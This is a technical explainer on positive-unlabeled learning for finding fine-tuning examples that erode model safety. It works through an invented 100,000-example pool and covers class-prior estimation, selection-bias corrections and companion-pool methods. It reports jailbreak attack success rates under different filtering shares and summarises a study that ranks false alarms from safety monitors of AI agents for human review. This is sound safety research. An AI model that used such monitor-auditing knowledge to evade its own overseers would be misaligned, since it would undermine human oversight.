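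For each candidate share t, the algorithm subtracts the references from the pool and rescales what is left:

(μᵤ − t μᵣ) / (1 − t)

If t is at most π, this is the average position of a possible dataset. If t is larger, the subtraction removes more reference-like examples than the pool contains, leaving a negative number of them, which no real dataset can have.

To detect this, the algorithm measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest point that a non-negative weighting of the available examples can produce. In theory, the distance is zero until t reaches π and then starts to rise. Sampling noise blurs the point where the rise begins, so the algorithm uses a binary search to find where the slope passes a threshold.

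This search is too coarse for a small π. It searches over λ = 1/(1 − t), starting with the range from 1 to 10 and stopping once the remaining interval is narrower than 0.04. With the published steps, the lowest share it can return is 3.4% and the next lowest is 9.5%, so it could never return 0.2%. A searcher could reduce the 0.04 tolerance, but Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that it must stay large compared with the numerical error in the distances.

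Sampling error also makes the share hard to estimate. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the size of the smaller sample. If that sample is 1,000 references, 1/√m is about 3%, and the actual error is some multiple of that.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the method on mixtures made from six standard datasets, and it matched or beat earlier methods on all but one dataset. Judging by the datasets' composition, only 4 of the 36 mixtures had less than 10% positives. The published errors are averaged over all the mixtures from each dataset, so they don't show how the method did on those four.

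The kernel method also has trouble with complex data. Garg and colleagues found that when half of the pool was positive, its estimate was off by 3 percentage points for handwritten digits but by 17 and 33 points for two tasks with photographs. The method compares every example with every other, which would take about 10 billion similarities for the invented pool and its references, so the searcher would probably have to use a sample of the pool.

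### Best-bin estimation

Garg and colleagues' estimator reduces each example to a single score before comparing the two distributions:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish some of the references from some of the pool, and hold out the rest of both.
2. Score the held-out examples.
3. For each cutoff c, compute r(c), the share of held-out references that score at least c, and u(c), the share of held-out pool examples that do.
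4. Find the cutoff that minimizes u(c) / r(c) plus a margin for sampling error, and report u(c) / r(c) at that cutoff.

To see why this works, let n(c) be the share of harmless examples that score at least c. If the references represent the eroding examples, then u(c) = π r(c) + (1 − π) n(c), and dividing by r(c) gives

u(c) / r(c) = π + (1 − π) n(c) / r(c)

Because the last term cannot be negative, every cutoff gives an upper bound on π, apart from sampling error. The bound is exact if no harmless example scores above the cutoff. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method.

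Suppose that the searcher with the invented pool holds out 500 references and 50,000 pool examples. The highest-scoring bin contains 200 of the references, or 40%, and 40 of the pool examples, or 0.08%. The estimate is

0.0008 / 0.40 = 0.002

so the searcher concludes that π is at most 0.2%. In a pool of 100,000 that is 200 examples, exactly the number that are openly harmful. But 5,000 examples erode safety. The bound is wrong because it depends on the references representing all of them.

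Even for the openly harmful examples, an estimate this small is easily distorted. If 0.1% of the harmless examples reached the top bin, they would add about 0.24 percentage points to the estimate, more than doubling it. The same contamination would hardly matter in a pool that was half positive.

The sampling error depends on how the searcher chooses the cutoff. If the cutoff is fixed in advance, the standard error is about 6 for the count of 40 and about 0.03 percentage points for the estimate. Garg and colleagues prove a bound that covers all cutoffs at once, so it still applies after the searcher has looked for the best one. With these sample sizes and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of 1.7 points in either direction, more than eight times the estimate.

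The margin in step 4 causes a less obvious problem. It is proportional to 1 / r(c) and does not shrink with π, so the algorithm tends to choose bins with many references. At the same confidence level, the margin is 18.4 points for the bin with 40% of the references and 8.2 points for a wider bin with 90% of them. If the wider bin contains 1% of the pool, its ratio is 1.1%. The algorithm would choose it, because 1.1 + 8.2 is less than 0.2 + 18.4, and would report 1.1%, over five times the share of openly harmful examples. A searcher who expects a very small share would do better to fix the cutoff beforehand.

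Garg and colleagues' main results are for pools that were 50% positive. Their full procedure, which alternates between estimating π and retraining the classifier, was off by 0.8 percentage points on IMDb movie reviews and by 22.5 points in the worst case, an image task with a simple network. An error of 0.8 points is small if the true share is 50%, but it is four times the true share if that share is 0.2%.

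### Why benign-looking examples drop out

The invented pool has three components. Let h(c), b(c) and n(c) be the shares of the openly harmful, benign-looking eroding and harmless examples that score at least c. Then

u(c) = 0.002 h(c) + 0.048 b(c) + 0.95 n(c)

The references resemble the openly harmful examples, so r(c) is equal to h(c), and the ratio becomes

u(c) / r(c) = 0.002 + [0.048 b(c) + 0.95 n(c)] / h(c)

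The bracketed term includes both the harmless examples and the eroding examples that look benign. Best-bin estimation picks the cutoff that makes this term small relative to h(c), so it treats both groups as contamination. A better classifier would exclude more of both groups from the top bin and bring the estimate closer to 0.2%. More data would only make the searcher more confident in that figure. The kernel estimator has the same limitation because it also estimates the largest share of the reference distribution that fits inside the pool.

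The estimate would rise if the benign-looking eroding examples scored more like the references. If the best bin contained 40% of the references, 10% of the benign-looking eroding examples and no harmless examples, the ratio would be 0.2% + 4.8% × (10/40), or 1.4%. It would reach 5% if the two groups had identical scores. A searcher could try to bring their scores closer by giving the classifier something other than the text, such as gradients or activations, but this would help only if the harmless examples did not also move closer to the references.

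Some estimators can handle milder mismatches between the references and the pool. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) describes a case with two kinds of positives, in a ratio of 30:70 among the labeled examples and 80:20 in the pool. If 5% of the pool is positive, the two kinds make up 4% and 1% of it. A single estimate based on all the labeled positives could not exceed 1% / 70%, or 1.4%. PULSNAR instead divides the labeled positives into clusters and estimates each cluster's share of the pool, which in the ideal case gives 4% + 1% = 5%. This only works if every kind has some labeled examples. Without benign-looking references, there is no cluster from which to estimate the missing 4.8%.

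Other approaches replace SCAR with different assumptions. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) discusses models that let labeled and unlabeled positives have different distributions but restrict the mathematical form of the differences. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies estimation without references, using two unlabeled datasets that must contain the same two distributions in different proportions. To use this method, the searcher would need a second pool with the same kinds of eroding and harmless examples but a different π, and it is hard to see how they could confirm that they had one.

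### Choosing how much to remove by experiment

Filters for fine-tuning data usually avoid the question by removing a fixed share of the pool, often 20%. Reddy and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They removed different shares of Tulu 3, trained Llama 3.2 1B on the rest and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with adversarial suffixes. One filter used a language model's safety grades and the other used gradient similarity to unsafe responses. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with its standard error:

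| Share removed | ASR with model judge | ASR with gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 38.0% ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 36.3% ± 1.9 | 35.0% ± 1.5 |
| 10% | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 33.7% ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 43.0% ± 2.5 | 39.0% ± 0.6 |

The ASR was lowest after removing 10% with the judge and 20% with the gradient filter, and rose when more was removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that, beyond those points, the filters start to remove data that supports safety. This is plausible because, with a 20% budget, the gradient filter deleted 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 intended to make models safer. One deleted example is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. But the sweep did not include random removal of the same amount, so the rise at 40% could also come from having less data.

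They also interpret the turning points as a sign of how much damaging data each filter can find. This is a reasonable way to compare filters, but neither 10% nor 20% is an estimate of π. Both filters used the same pool, so if the turning point measured π, it should have been the same for both.

The best share to remove depends on how well the filter ranks the examples and on what it costs to lose the harmless ones. Imagine a filter that distributes the 5,000 eroding examples in the invented pool like this:

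| Part of the ranking | Eroding | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Next 10% | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Next 20% | 500 | 19,500 |
| Remaining 60% | 300 | 59,700 |

Suppose losing 30 harmless examples harms safety as much as removing one eroding example helps it. Removing the second group is then worthwhile, because losing its 8,800 harmless examples cancels the benefit of removing about 290 eroding ones, and the group contains more than that. Removing the third group is not worthwhile, because losing its 19,500 harmless examples cancels the benefit of removing 650 eroding ones, and the group contains only 500. The best of these choices is therefore to remove 20%. If losing just 5 harmless examples did as much harm, it would be best to stop at 10%, even though π is 5% in both cases.

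The turning points in the experiment are also imprecise. For the judge, the improvement from 38.0% to 35.0% is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The gradient filter's improvement between 10% and 20% is clearer, at 3.3 points with a standard error of 1.2. But the true minimum could be anywhere between 10% and 40%, since Reddy and colleagues tested no other values in that range.

A sweep like this at least measures what the searcher cares about without assuming SCAR or estimating π. This one required 27 training runs on a small model. A searcher who uses a sweep to choose the removal share should measure the final ASR on a different set of harmful requests, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

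## What goes wrong when references were chosen because they look harmful?

The 75% precision in the worked case depended on SCAR, which fails when people choose references because they look harmful. In the invented pool, 4,800 of the 5,000 eroding examples don't look harmful, so they would never be chosen. Several existing corrections for biased labels can help when some kinds of positives are less likely to be labeled than others, but not when a kind is never labeled at all.

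### Labels that depend on the features

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) replaced SCAR with a weaker assumption called *selected at random* (SAR). Under SAR, the propensity e(x) may vary with the features x, but among positives with the same features, chance alone decides which are labeled. In their survey, Bekker and Davis give the example of diagnosed patients, who are a biased sample of the sick because whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on symptom severity and socioeconomic status.

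The derivation under SCAR still applies, except that e(x) takes the place of the constant c:

p(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · p(y = 1 | x)

An example can now rank highly either because examples of its kind often weaken safety or because people often pick the examples of that kind that weaken safety as references.

Harmful references probably satisfy SAR if x includes the full text, because the person choosing them has little other information to use. Together, the references and the invented pool contain 1,200 openly harmful examples, of which 1,000 are labeled, giving a propensity of about 83%. They also contain 4,800 benign-looking eroding examples, none of which are labeled, so the propensity for those is 0.

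### One product, two unknowns

The data reveal only the product of e(x) and p(y = 1 | x). Suppose that 4% of the examples of some kind have labels. Perhaps 5% of them are eroding and people labeled most of those:

0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

Or perhaps 80% are eroding and people labeled very few:

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The searcher should keep the unlabeled examples of this kind in the first case, where about 1% of them erode safety, and delete them in the second, where 79% do. More data of the same sort would not help the searcher tell which case applies, because both produce labels at the same rate.

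Bekker and Davis call the problem "ill-defined" for this reason. They also point out that setting e(x) to 1 everywhere always fits the data perfectly. That would mean every eroding example is already labeled, so none remain in the pool.

Assumptions about the mathematical form of the two factors can narrow the possibilities. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the data determine both factors if each is a logistic function of the features, with different parameters. (A logistic function turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.) *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) makes a more cautious claim, that certain parametric assumptions identify the two functions but not which is which. In the example above, a searcher might learn that the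 factors are 80% and 5% without learning which is the propensity. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, give two sets of assumptions, either of which determines the propensity uniquely. One restricts how the data are distributed, and the other restricts the data less but fixes the form of the propensity.

A formula of this kind would produce an estimate even for benign-looking examples. A logistic propensity is never exactly zero, so a searcher who fitted one to harmful references would get a small positive propensity for a packing list, along with an estimate of how many packing lists erode safety. Because the references include no packing lists, that estimate would be extrapolated from openly harmful examples, and the searcher would have no way to check it.

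### A propensity of zero

If the propensity e(x) is 0, then p(s = 1 | x) is 0 whatever p(y = 1 | x) is. For example, if one kind of bulleted list always erodes safety and one kind of recipe never does, but nobody would choose either as a harmful reference, then p(s = 1 | x) is 0 for both. Dividing p(s = 1 | x) by e(x) normally recovers p(y = 1 | x), but for the lists this gives 0/0.

Methods that correct for biased labels therefore require e(x) to be above zero for essentially every positive. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) call this the *positivity condition* in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*. It is a separate requirement from SAR, and it is the one that harmful references violate. Knowing the propensities exactly would not solve the problem, because the searcher in the invented pool could be certain that nobody labels benign-looking examples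 and still not know which of them erode safety.

Very small propensities are almost as bad. Suppose each of the 4,800 benign-looking eroding examples had a 1 in 4,800 chance of being among the references. On average, the references would include one of them, which would have to represent all 4,800, and about 37% of the time they would include none.

Hammoudeh and Lowd excluded selection-bias methods from their experiments on unrepresentative positives because those methods require conditions that arbitrary labeled positives do not meet. Their own approach uses a second unlabeled dataset instead.

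### How the learner treats the missing examples

The unbiased PU risk shows what happens to the benign-looking examples during training:

R = π Rₚ⁺ + Rᵤ⁻ − π Rₚ⁻

The reference averages, Rₚ⁺ and Rₚ⁻, include no benign-looking examples, while the pool average, Rᵤ⁻, includes all 4,800 of them, labeled "harmless". Under SCAR, the last term cancels the effect of those false labels. Here it doesn't do so for the benign-looking examples, so the learner treats them as confirmed negatives. Unless they share features with the references, better training will only lower their scores.

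It might seem that the searcher could fix this by supplying the true π of 5%. But the formula would then subtract the equivalent of 5,000 openly harmful examples from a pool that contains 200. Take a classifier that flags every openly harmful example and nothing else. It has Rₚ⁻ = 1 and Rᵤ⁻ = 0.002, so the estimated contribution of the harmless examples is

0.002 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.048

or minus 4,800 examples. A negative estimate earlier was a sign that a network had memorized its references. This classifier has memorized nothing, since it also recognizes all 200 openly harmful examples in the pool. The estimate is negative because the references represent only 4% of the eroding examples.

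The non-negative estimator, nnPU, replaces the −0.048 with zero. The classifier could then flag another 4,800 pool examples, of any kind, and the estimate would still be zero. Counting each error as a loss of 1:

| Flagged besides the 200 openly harmful examples | nnPU risk | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.8% |
| The 4,800 benign-looking eroding examples | 0 | 0% |
| 4,800 harmless examples | 0 | 9.6% |

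Hammoudeh and Lowd's absolute-value correction gives the first classifier a risk of 0.048 and the other two a risk of 0. Minimizing this risk therefore pushes the learner to flag about 4,800 more examples, but doesn't determine which ones. A real network would probably flag those most like the references, such as refusals of harmful requests or lessons on computer security. Deleting refusals could make the fine-tuned model less safe.

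The estimators in the previous section would, at best, give π as 0.2%. With that value, the subtraction gives exactly zero, so the classifier that flags only the 200 openly harmful examples appears to be perfect.

### The 75% precision, recalculated

The rule in the worked case flagged 90% of held-out references and 6% of the pool, from which the searcher inferred that 75% of the flagged examples were eroding. If the references represent only openly harmful examples, the 90% applies only to those, so the rule flags 180 of the 200. The other 5,820 flags fall somewhere among the remaining 99,800 examples. If they fall at random, the rule flags about 5.8% of the benign-looking eroding examples and the same share of the harmless ones:

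| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign-looking eroding | 280 | 4,520 | 4,800 |
| Harmless | 5,540 | 89,460 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |

Only 460 of the 6,000 flagged examples are eroding, a precision of about 7.7%, compared with 5% for examples chosen at random. After the searcher removes the flagged examples, 4.8% of the remaining examples are eroding, rather than the 0.5% calculated earlier.

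The flags may not fall at random. The rule's precision would be 3% if it missed every benign-looking eroding example and 83% if it caught them all. The original figure of 75% would be right if the rule caught 90% of them, the same share as for the references. In each case the searcher would see the same two numbers, 90% and 6%. Holding out more references would not distinguish these cases, because those references would be openly harmful too. A removal test could distinguish them, because it measures the safety of the trained model.

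### What the corrections would require

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, which they call the *propensity attributes*. If these are discrete, the searcher can group examples that share the same values. Within each group the propensity is constant, so SCAR holds and the standard methods apply. Each group also needs its own way of identifying some positives with certainty. For classifying web pages as commercial, Bekker and Davis suggest a "buy" button, which shows that a page is commercial whatever tags the labeler saw.

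Grouping by topic, like PULSNAR's clusters, could correct a bias toward fraud over weapons among the references. But the collectors also required the references to look harmful, so looking harmful must be a propensity attribute too. This attribute divides the invented pool into 200 examples that look harmful and 99,800 that do not. All 1,000 references look harmful, so there are no labeled positives from which to learn about the second group.

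Bekker and Davis also developed SAR-EM, an algorithm that learns the classifier and the propensity together. It starts from a classifier trained under SCAR. In each round it estimates the probability that an unlabeled example is positive,

f(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − f(x) · e(x))

where f(x) is the current classifier's estimate of p(y = 1 | x), and then retrains both models using these probabilities. To steer away from the solution in which every propensity is 1, it shrinks the propensities slightly each time. But the expression can never exceed f(x), and equals it only when e(x) is 0. If a packing list starts with a probability of 1%, this step leaves it at 1% or lowers it. Retraining can raise it only if the list resembles examples that already have higher probabilities.

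SAR-EM would also work poorly with a class prior this low. Bekker and Davis compared nine methods on data where SCAR held, and SAR-EM estimated π with the smallest average error, but that error was still 8 percentage points.

Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, make a different assumption, that the more likely an example is to be positive, the more likely it is to have a label. That would be reasonable for a disease that doctors diagnose most often in the clearest cases. Their method can then rank examples by their chance of having a label, without knowing the propensity. For a fine-tuning pool, the assumption would mean that people label the examples most likely to erode safety. The kinds of example that never appear among the references all have zero chance of having a label, so they would all have to be equally likely to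 erode safety. In the invented pool, the 99,800 examples that don't look harmful would each have a 4.8% chance of being eroding, and the searcher could do no better than remove some of them at random.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* gives more weight to the kinds of positives that people rarely label. A reference with propensity e(x) counts as 1/e(x) positives, including itself. With the true propensities for the invented pool, each reference would count as 1.2 examples, for a total of 1,200. That total equals the number of openly harmful examples (1,000 among the references and 200 in the pool) and leaves out the other 4,800.

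Bekker and colleagues also show how errors in the estimated propensity affect the result. If a positive has a true propensity e(x) and the searcher uses an estimate ê(x), it counts on average as e(x)/ê(x) examples. If the estimate is half the true value, the positive counts twice on average. If the true propensity is 0, the positive contributes nothing, whatever the estimate.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, use normalized weights that add up to 1, which reduces the effect of underestimating all the propensities together:

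ωᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ)

Wang and colleagues replace the plain averages over references, Rₚ⁺ and Rₚ⁻, with averages that use these weights. In one experiment, the positives were handwritten even digits, and the five digits' shares of the labels ranged from 3% to 65%. The weights raised nnPU's accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5%. In another, the positives were photographs of four kinds of vehicle. The weights improved the accuracy of a method called Dist-PU by 2.5 percentage points when the rarest kind had 3% of the labels, but by only 1.4 points when a more extreme bias left two kinds with 2% and 4%. They attribute the smaller gain to propensities close to zero.

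Every digit and vehicle had some labels in these experiments, whereas examples that look benign but weaken safety have none. PUe's weights add up to 1 over the references, so it can shift weight between fraud and weapons examples but cannot give any to packing lists.

Clustering avoids estimating the propensity. In *PU classification under Non-SCAR*, Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026) mix some or all of the labeled positives into the unlabeled data and divide the result into two clusters. They treat the cluster with more labeled positives as positive and the other as negative, then train a logistic regression on these labels. They repeat the procedure and average the models. On 13 real datasets and one synthetic one, regularized versions of this method generally matched or beat the approach of treating all unlabeled examples as negative, especially in accuracy, though that approach remained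 competitive in AUC.

At least 30% of the positives had labels in those experiments. In a fine-tuning pool, the method would work only if benign-looking examples that weaken safety fell into the same cluster as examples about fraud and weapons. If the clusters followed subject matter, the benign-looking examples would end up with the recipes, and the learner would train on them as negatives.

In a 2026 method, Kumagai and colleagues attach a confidence score to each labeled positive, ideally p(y = 1 | x), the probability that an example with those features is positive. This makes it possible to separate the two factors. If 4% of examples of some kind have labels and the confidence is 80%, the propensity must be 4% / 80% = 5%. The method weights each labeled positive by its confidence divided by its estimated chance of having a label. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, because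 any transformation that preserves their order leaves the best possible ranking unchanged.

Kumagai and colleagues tested the method with π between 5% and 20% and only 25 to 100 labeled positives, values similar to those in the search for eroding examples. Averaged over those values of π, its AUC on handwritten digits was 0.898, compared with 0.884 for Kato and colleagues' method and 0.820 for nnPU. It was either the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best on all six main datasets. However, the confidence scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 examples with both positive and negative labels, and someone with that much labeled data would hardly need PU learning. The researchers also tried scores based on agreement among human annotators on two image datasets, and the method again did about as well as the best alternative. On one of these datasets, the average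 score was close to 1, and replacing all the scores with 1 made almost no difference.

The scores for harmful references would probably also be close to 1, and so add little, because nearly any detailed answer to a harmful request is likely to erode safety. More importantly, the method attaches scores only to labeled positives and depends on the positivity condition, so it gives no information about a packing list in the pool. If the searcher could get reliable scores for packing lists, they would already have solved most of the problem.

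Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) adjust the classifier's threshold in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*. Changing the threshold can flag more or fewer examples, but it cannot separate lists that weaken safety from harmless ones with the same scores.

### False alarms from agent safety monitors

No published experiment appears to test these corrections on fine-tuning data, and the same is true of standard PU estimators. The closest test of PU learning with this kind of bias concerns a different safety problem, false alarms from monitors that watch language-model agents (models that act through software tools). *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers four settings, in which between 39% and 58% of the alarms concerned safe behavior.

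Yan and colleagues wanted to rank a monitor's likely false alarms first for human review, so in their study "positive" means *safe*. The labeled positives are records of agent behavior that the monitor accepted and that are verified as safe. The hidden positives are safe records that the monitor rejected, mixed with genuine alarms. The monitor's decision separates the two groups of safe records, much as a judgment about whether a text looks harmful separates harmful references from benign-looking examples that erode safety.

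Each of the four settings pairs one of two benchmarks with a monitor. For training, the researchers had 40 verified-safe records and 249 to 949 unlabeled alarms per setting. They ranked 510 other alarms in total, 239 of them false, and looked at the true labels only after the rankings were final.

Their method first trains a classifier to distinguish the accepted safe records from the alarms, then uses it to shift the safe records toward the boundary between the two groups in the monitor's internal representation. It also reduces the penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that might be false. Finally, it combines the rankings of three separately trained models and refines the result using similarities among the alarms and the safe records.

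The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when more false alarms rank near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.49, judging by the share of false alarms in each setting.

| Ranking method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| The monitor's own risk score | 0.534 |
| nnPU | 0.534 |
| SAR-EM | 0.541 |
| One-class classifier trained on the safe records | 0.577 |
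| A language model judging each alarm | 0.578 |
| PULDA, the best of eight existing PU methods | 0.592 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 |

The full method scored 0.6444, which was 5.3 to 17.0 percentage points higher than the eight PU methods. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, or 27, the full method found an average of 22.7 false ones, compared with 17.0 for PULDA.

The results for the older methods are more relevant to harmful references. nnPU, which assumes SCAR, did no better than the monitor's own score. SAR-EM, which models the selection, added less than one percentage point. Six of the eight PU methods did worse than a one-class classifier, which learns only what the safe records look like and ignores the unlabeled alarms. (One table in the paper gives the monitor's score of 0.534, while another leaves the entry blank as unavailable, so comparisons with the monitor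 need some caution.)

The study also shows how much an estimate of the class prior can understate the true value. To decide how many alarms to protect from the penalty, the method compares how often alarms and accepted safe records reach high scores, much as best-bin estimation does. The resulting shares were between 1.0% and 2.4%, while the true shares in the test alarms were between 39% and 58%. Yan and colleagues say their figure measures only the safe alarms that the labeled records support, and don't present it as an estimate of π. As an estimate of π, it would be too low by a factor of at least 20. Multiplying the figure by up to eight changed nnPU's AUPRC by less than 0.01, although even the largest of these values was well below the true share.

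Correcting for the selection accounts for only part of the method's success. A basic version of the model scored 0.584. Shifting the safe records and protecting plausible false alarms raised this to 0.604, and the remaining steps, which combine models and use the structure of the data, added another 0.041. The method's score also rose with more labeled safe records, from 0.593 with 10 per setting to 0.665 with 80.

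The researchers repeated the test on a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, of which 638, or 16%, were false. The method's AUPRC was 0.287, compared with 0.244 for PULDA and 0.170 for the monitor's own score. Of the 5% of alarms that the method ranked as most likely to be false, 94 were false and more than half were genuine. That may be good enough for setting the order of a human review, which is the method's purpose. It would be wasteful to delete training examples automatically on this basis, and the task would be even harder in a fine-tuning pool where only 5% of the examples erode safety.

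These results suggest that a learner can sometimes find positives that the selection excluded. But the accepted and rejected records in this study both show agents behaving safely on similar kinds of tasks. Some accepted records were probably close to being rejected, and shifting those toward the boundary may produce something like a real false alarm. Shifting a request for help with fraud toward the rest of a fine-tuning pool might produce a borderline question about fraud. It would produce something like a packing list only if the request and the list shared features that are not apparent from their text.

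## Can hidden examples be found if they share nothing with the references?

Hidden examples that share nothing with the references can be found if the searcher also has a suitable second unlabeled pool. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved this in the 2020 paper that introduced the absolute-value correction. Their method learns what harmless examples look like and flags everything else in the fine-tuning pool, so the hidden examples need not resemble the references. But it requires harmless examples to have the same distribution in both pools. This is hard to arrange with fine-tuning data, where harmless examples on an unfamiliar subject can be mistaken for ones that weaken safety.

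### What one pool can guarantee

With only the references and one pool, the guarantees are weak. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) gives an upper bound on a PU classifier's error when the labeled positives may come from any distribution. The bound includes a penalty of 2γd, where γ is a weight that the learner chooses and d measures how far the references differ from the pool's eroding examples, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 2 if they don't overlap.

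In the invented pool, 96% of the eroding examples look benign and no reference does, so d is 2 × 0.96, or 1.92, for a classifier that can tell the two kinds apart. The best choice of γ is 2π, or 0.1, which makes the penalty 2 × 0.1 × 1.92, or about 38%. The bound therefore allows an error rate above 38%, whereas flagging nothing has an error rate of 5%. More data would not reduce the penalty. A weak guarantee doesn't prove that every learner must fail, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that learning from arbitrary positives is impossible without a further assumption.

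Taking the references from another source can make learning harder even if they cover every kind of eroding example. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that when references may also include examples unlike anything in the pool, the amount of data a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their algorithm for this case first discards any reference with no pool example nearby.

### Finding what is left over

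Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that the references represent the eroding examples in the second unlabeled set (the *companion pool*), and that harmless examples have the same distribution in the companion and fine-tuning pools. They place no restriction on the eroding examples in the fine-tuning pool, whose *support* (the set of examples with non-zero probability) need not overlap with the references' support.

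Let r(x) be the distribution of the references, n(x) that of harmless examples and q(x) that of the eroding examples in the fine-tuning pool. If πᵥ is the eroding share of the companion pool, the companion pool v(x) and the fine-tuning pool u(x) are the mixtures

v(x) = πᵥ r(x) + (1 − πᵥ) n(x)
u(x) = π q(x) + (1 − π) n(x)

The searcher has samples from r, v and u. The first equation gives the harmless distribution, and the second then gives the hidden positives:

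n(x) = [v(x) − πᵥ r(x)] / (1 − πᵥ)
π q(x) = u(x) − (1 − π) n(x)

The references appear only in the first subtraction, where they serve to clean the companion pool. Neither step compares them with q(x).

Suppose that numbered how-to lists make up 5% of the harmless examples in the companion pool. If harmless examples are alike in both pools, the 95,000 in the invented fine-tuning pool should include 4,750 such lists. If the searcher counts 9,000, the surplus is 4,250, so about 47% of the lists must be eroding. The searcher can conclude this even if none of the references is a list. Identifying the eroding lists would require features that distinguish between kinds of list.

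Without the assumption about harmless examples, both classes could differ arbitrarily between the pools. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is then again impossible unless there is more data or other assumptions are made. If only the harmless examples differ, the companion pool is unnecessary, because the references already represent the eroding examples in the fine-tuning pool.

### Two steps or one recursive formula

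Nobody knows these distributions in practice, so Hammoudeh and Lowd work with average losses, as in the PU risk. Their first approach has two steps. The searcher trains an ordinary PU classifier on the references and the companion pool to estimate a(x), the probability that a companion example is harmless. Weighting every companion example by a(x) turns the companion pool into a stand-in for a set of harmless examples. An openly harmful example should get a weight near 0 and a recipe a weight near 1. If the companion pool has m examples and ℓ(xᵢ) is the loss on the i-th, the estimated average loss on harmless examples is

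Rₙ = (1/m) Σᵢ a(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ) / (1 − πᵥ)

This is correct on average if the values of a(x) are exact. It also approaches the true loss as the amount of data grows, if the first classifier can learn a(x).

The second step trains a new classifier to distinguish the stand-in set from the fine-tuning pool. This is PU learning with the labels reversed. The harmless class now has the known examples, and the loss on eroding examples comes from a subtraction:

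R = |Rᵤ⁺ − (1 − π) Rₙ⁺| + (1 − π) Rₙ⁻

The plus and minus signs mean the same as in the PU risk. Rᵤ⁺ is the average loss from labeling the whole fine-tuning pool "eroding", and (1 − π) Rₙ⁺ is the part of that loss from harmless examples. A variant of this step also uses the references as positives, which can help if they overlap with the hidden examples.

The other approach, *positive-unlabeled recursive risk* (PURR), trains only one classifier. It uses the same formula for R but gets the two harmless losses from a further subtraction, in which Rᵥ is the average loss on the companion pool and Rᵣ the average loss on the references:

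Rₙ⁺ = |Rᵥ⁺ − πᵥ Rᵣ⁺| / (1 − πᵥ)
Rₙ⁻ = |Rᵥ⁻ − πᵥ Rᵣ⁻| / (1 − πᵥ)

PURR avoids passing mistakes from one classifier to the next, but it is harder to optimize because it contains three subtractions, one nested inside another. In the main experiments, a two-step method nearly always did better.

Hammoudeh and Lowd assume π and πᵥ are known, but they suggest estimating π by drawing a sample of harmless examples from the companion pool, including each example with probability a(x), and then using a standard estimator to find what share of the fine-tuning pool has the same distribution. That share is 1 − π. If π is 5%, an error of one percentage point is small relative to the harmless share of 95%, but it changes the estimate of π by a fifth.

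### Tests with disjoint positives

To test the methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd built tasks in which the labeled and hidden positives belonged to entirely different categories. For MNIST, the labeled positives were the digits 1 and 3, the hidden positives were 5 and 7, and the negatives were 0 and 2. The other tasks used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each error rate is the average of 100 trials:

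| Dataset | Negatives | Labeled positives | Hidden positives | Two-step | PURR | nnPU | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | misc, rec | alt, comp | soc, talk | 5.6% | 5.9% | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deer, horses | Cats, dogs | Planes, cars | 11.2% | 14.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |

The two-step method used no labels for the hidden positives and came within 2 to 4 percentage points of full supervision, which means training on the target pool with all its labels. On CIFAR-10, where half of the test images were positive, nnPU did little better than guessing. It learned from cats and dogs, which look more like deer and horses than like planes.

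In a more extreme synthetic test, the labeled positives had exactly the same distribution as the negatives, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's methods still found a good boundary. This makes sense because the companion pool then consists entirely of examples that look like negatives, which is all the second step requires.

The two-step method's added complexity reduces accuracy when there is no shift to correct. With representative positives on MNIST, its error rate was 11.6%, compared with 5.5% for nnPU. The method also works better when the companion pool contains few positives, because the negatives are then easier to identify. In a task where only 7s and 9s had labels but the positives to find were all the odd digits, its error rose from 6.0% to 14.8% as the positive share of the companion pool rose from 29% to 71%.

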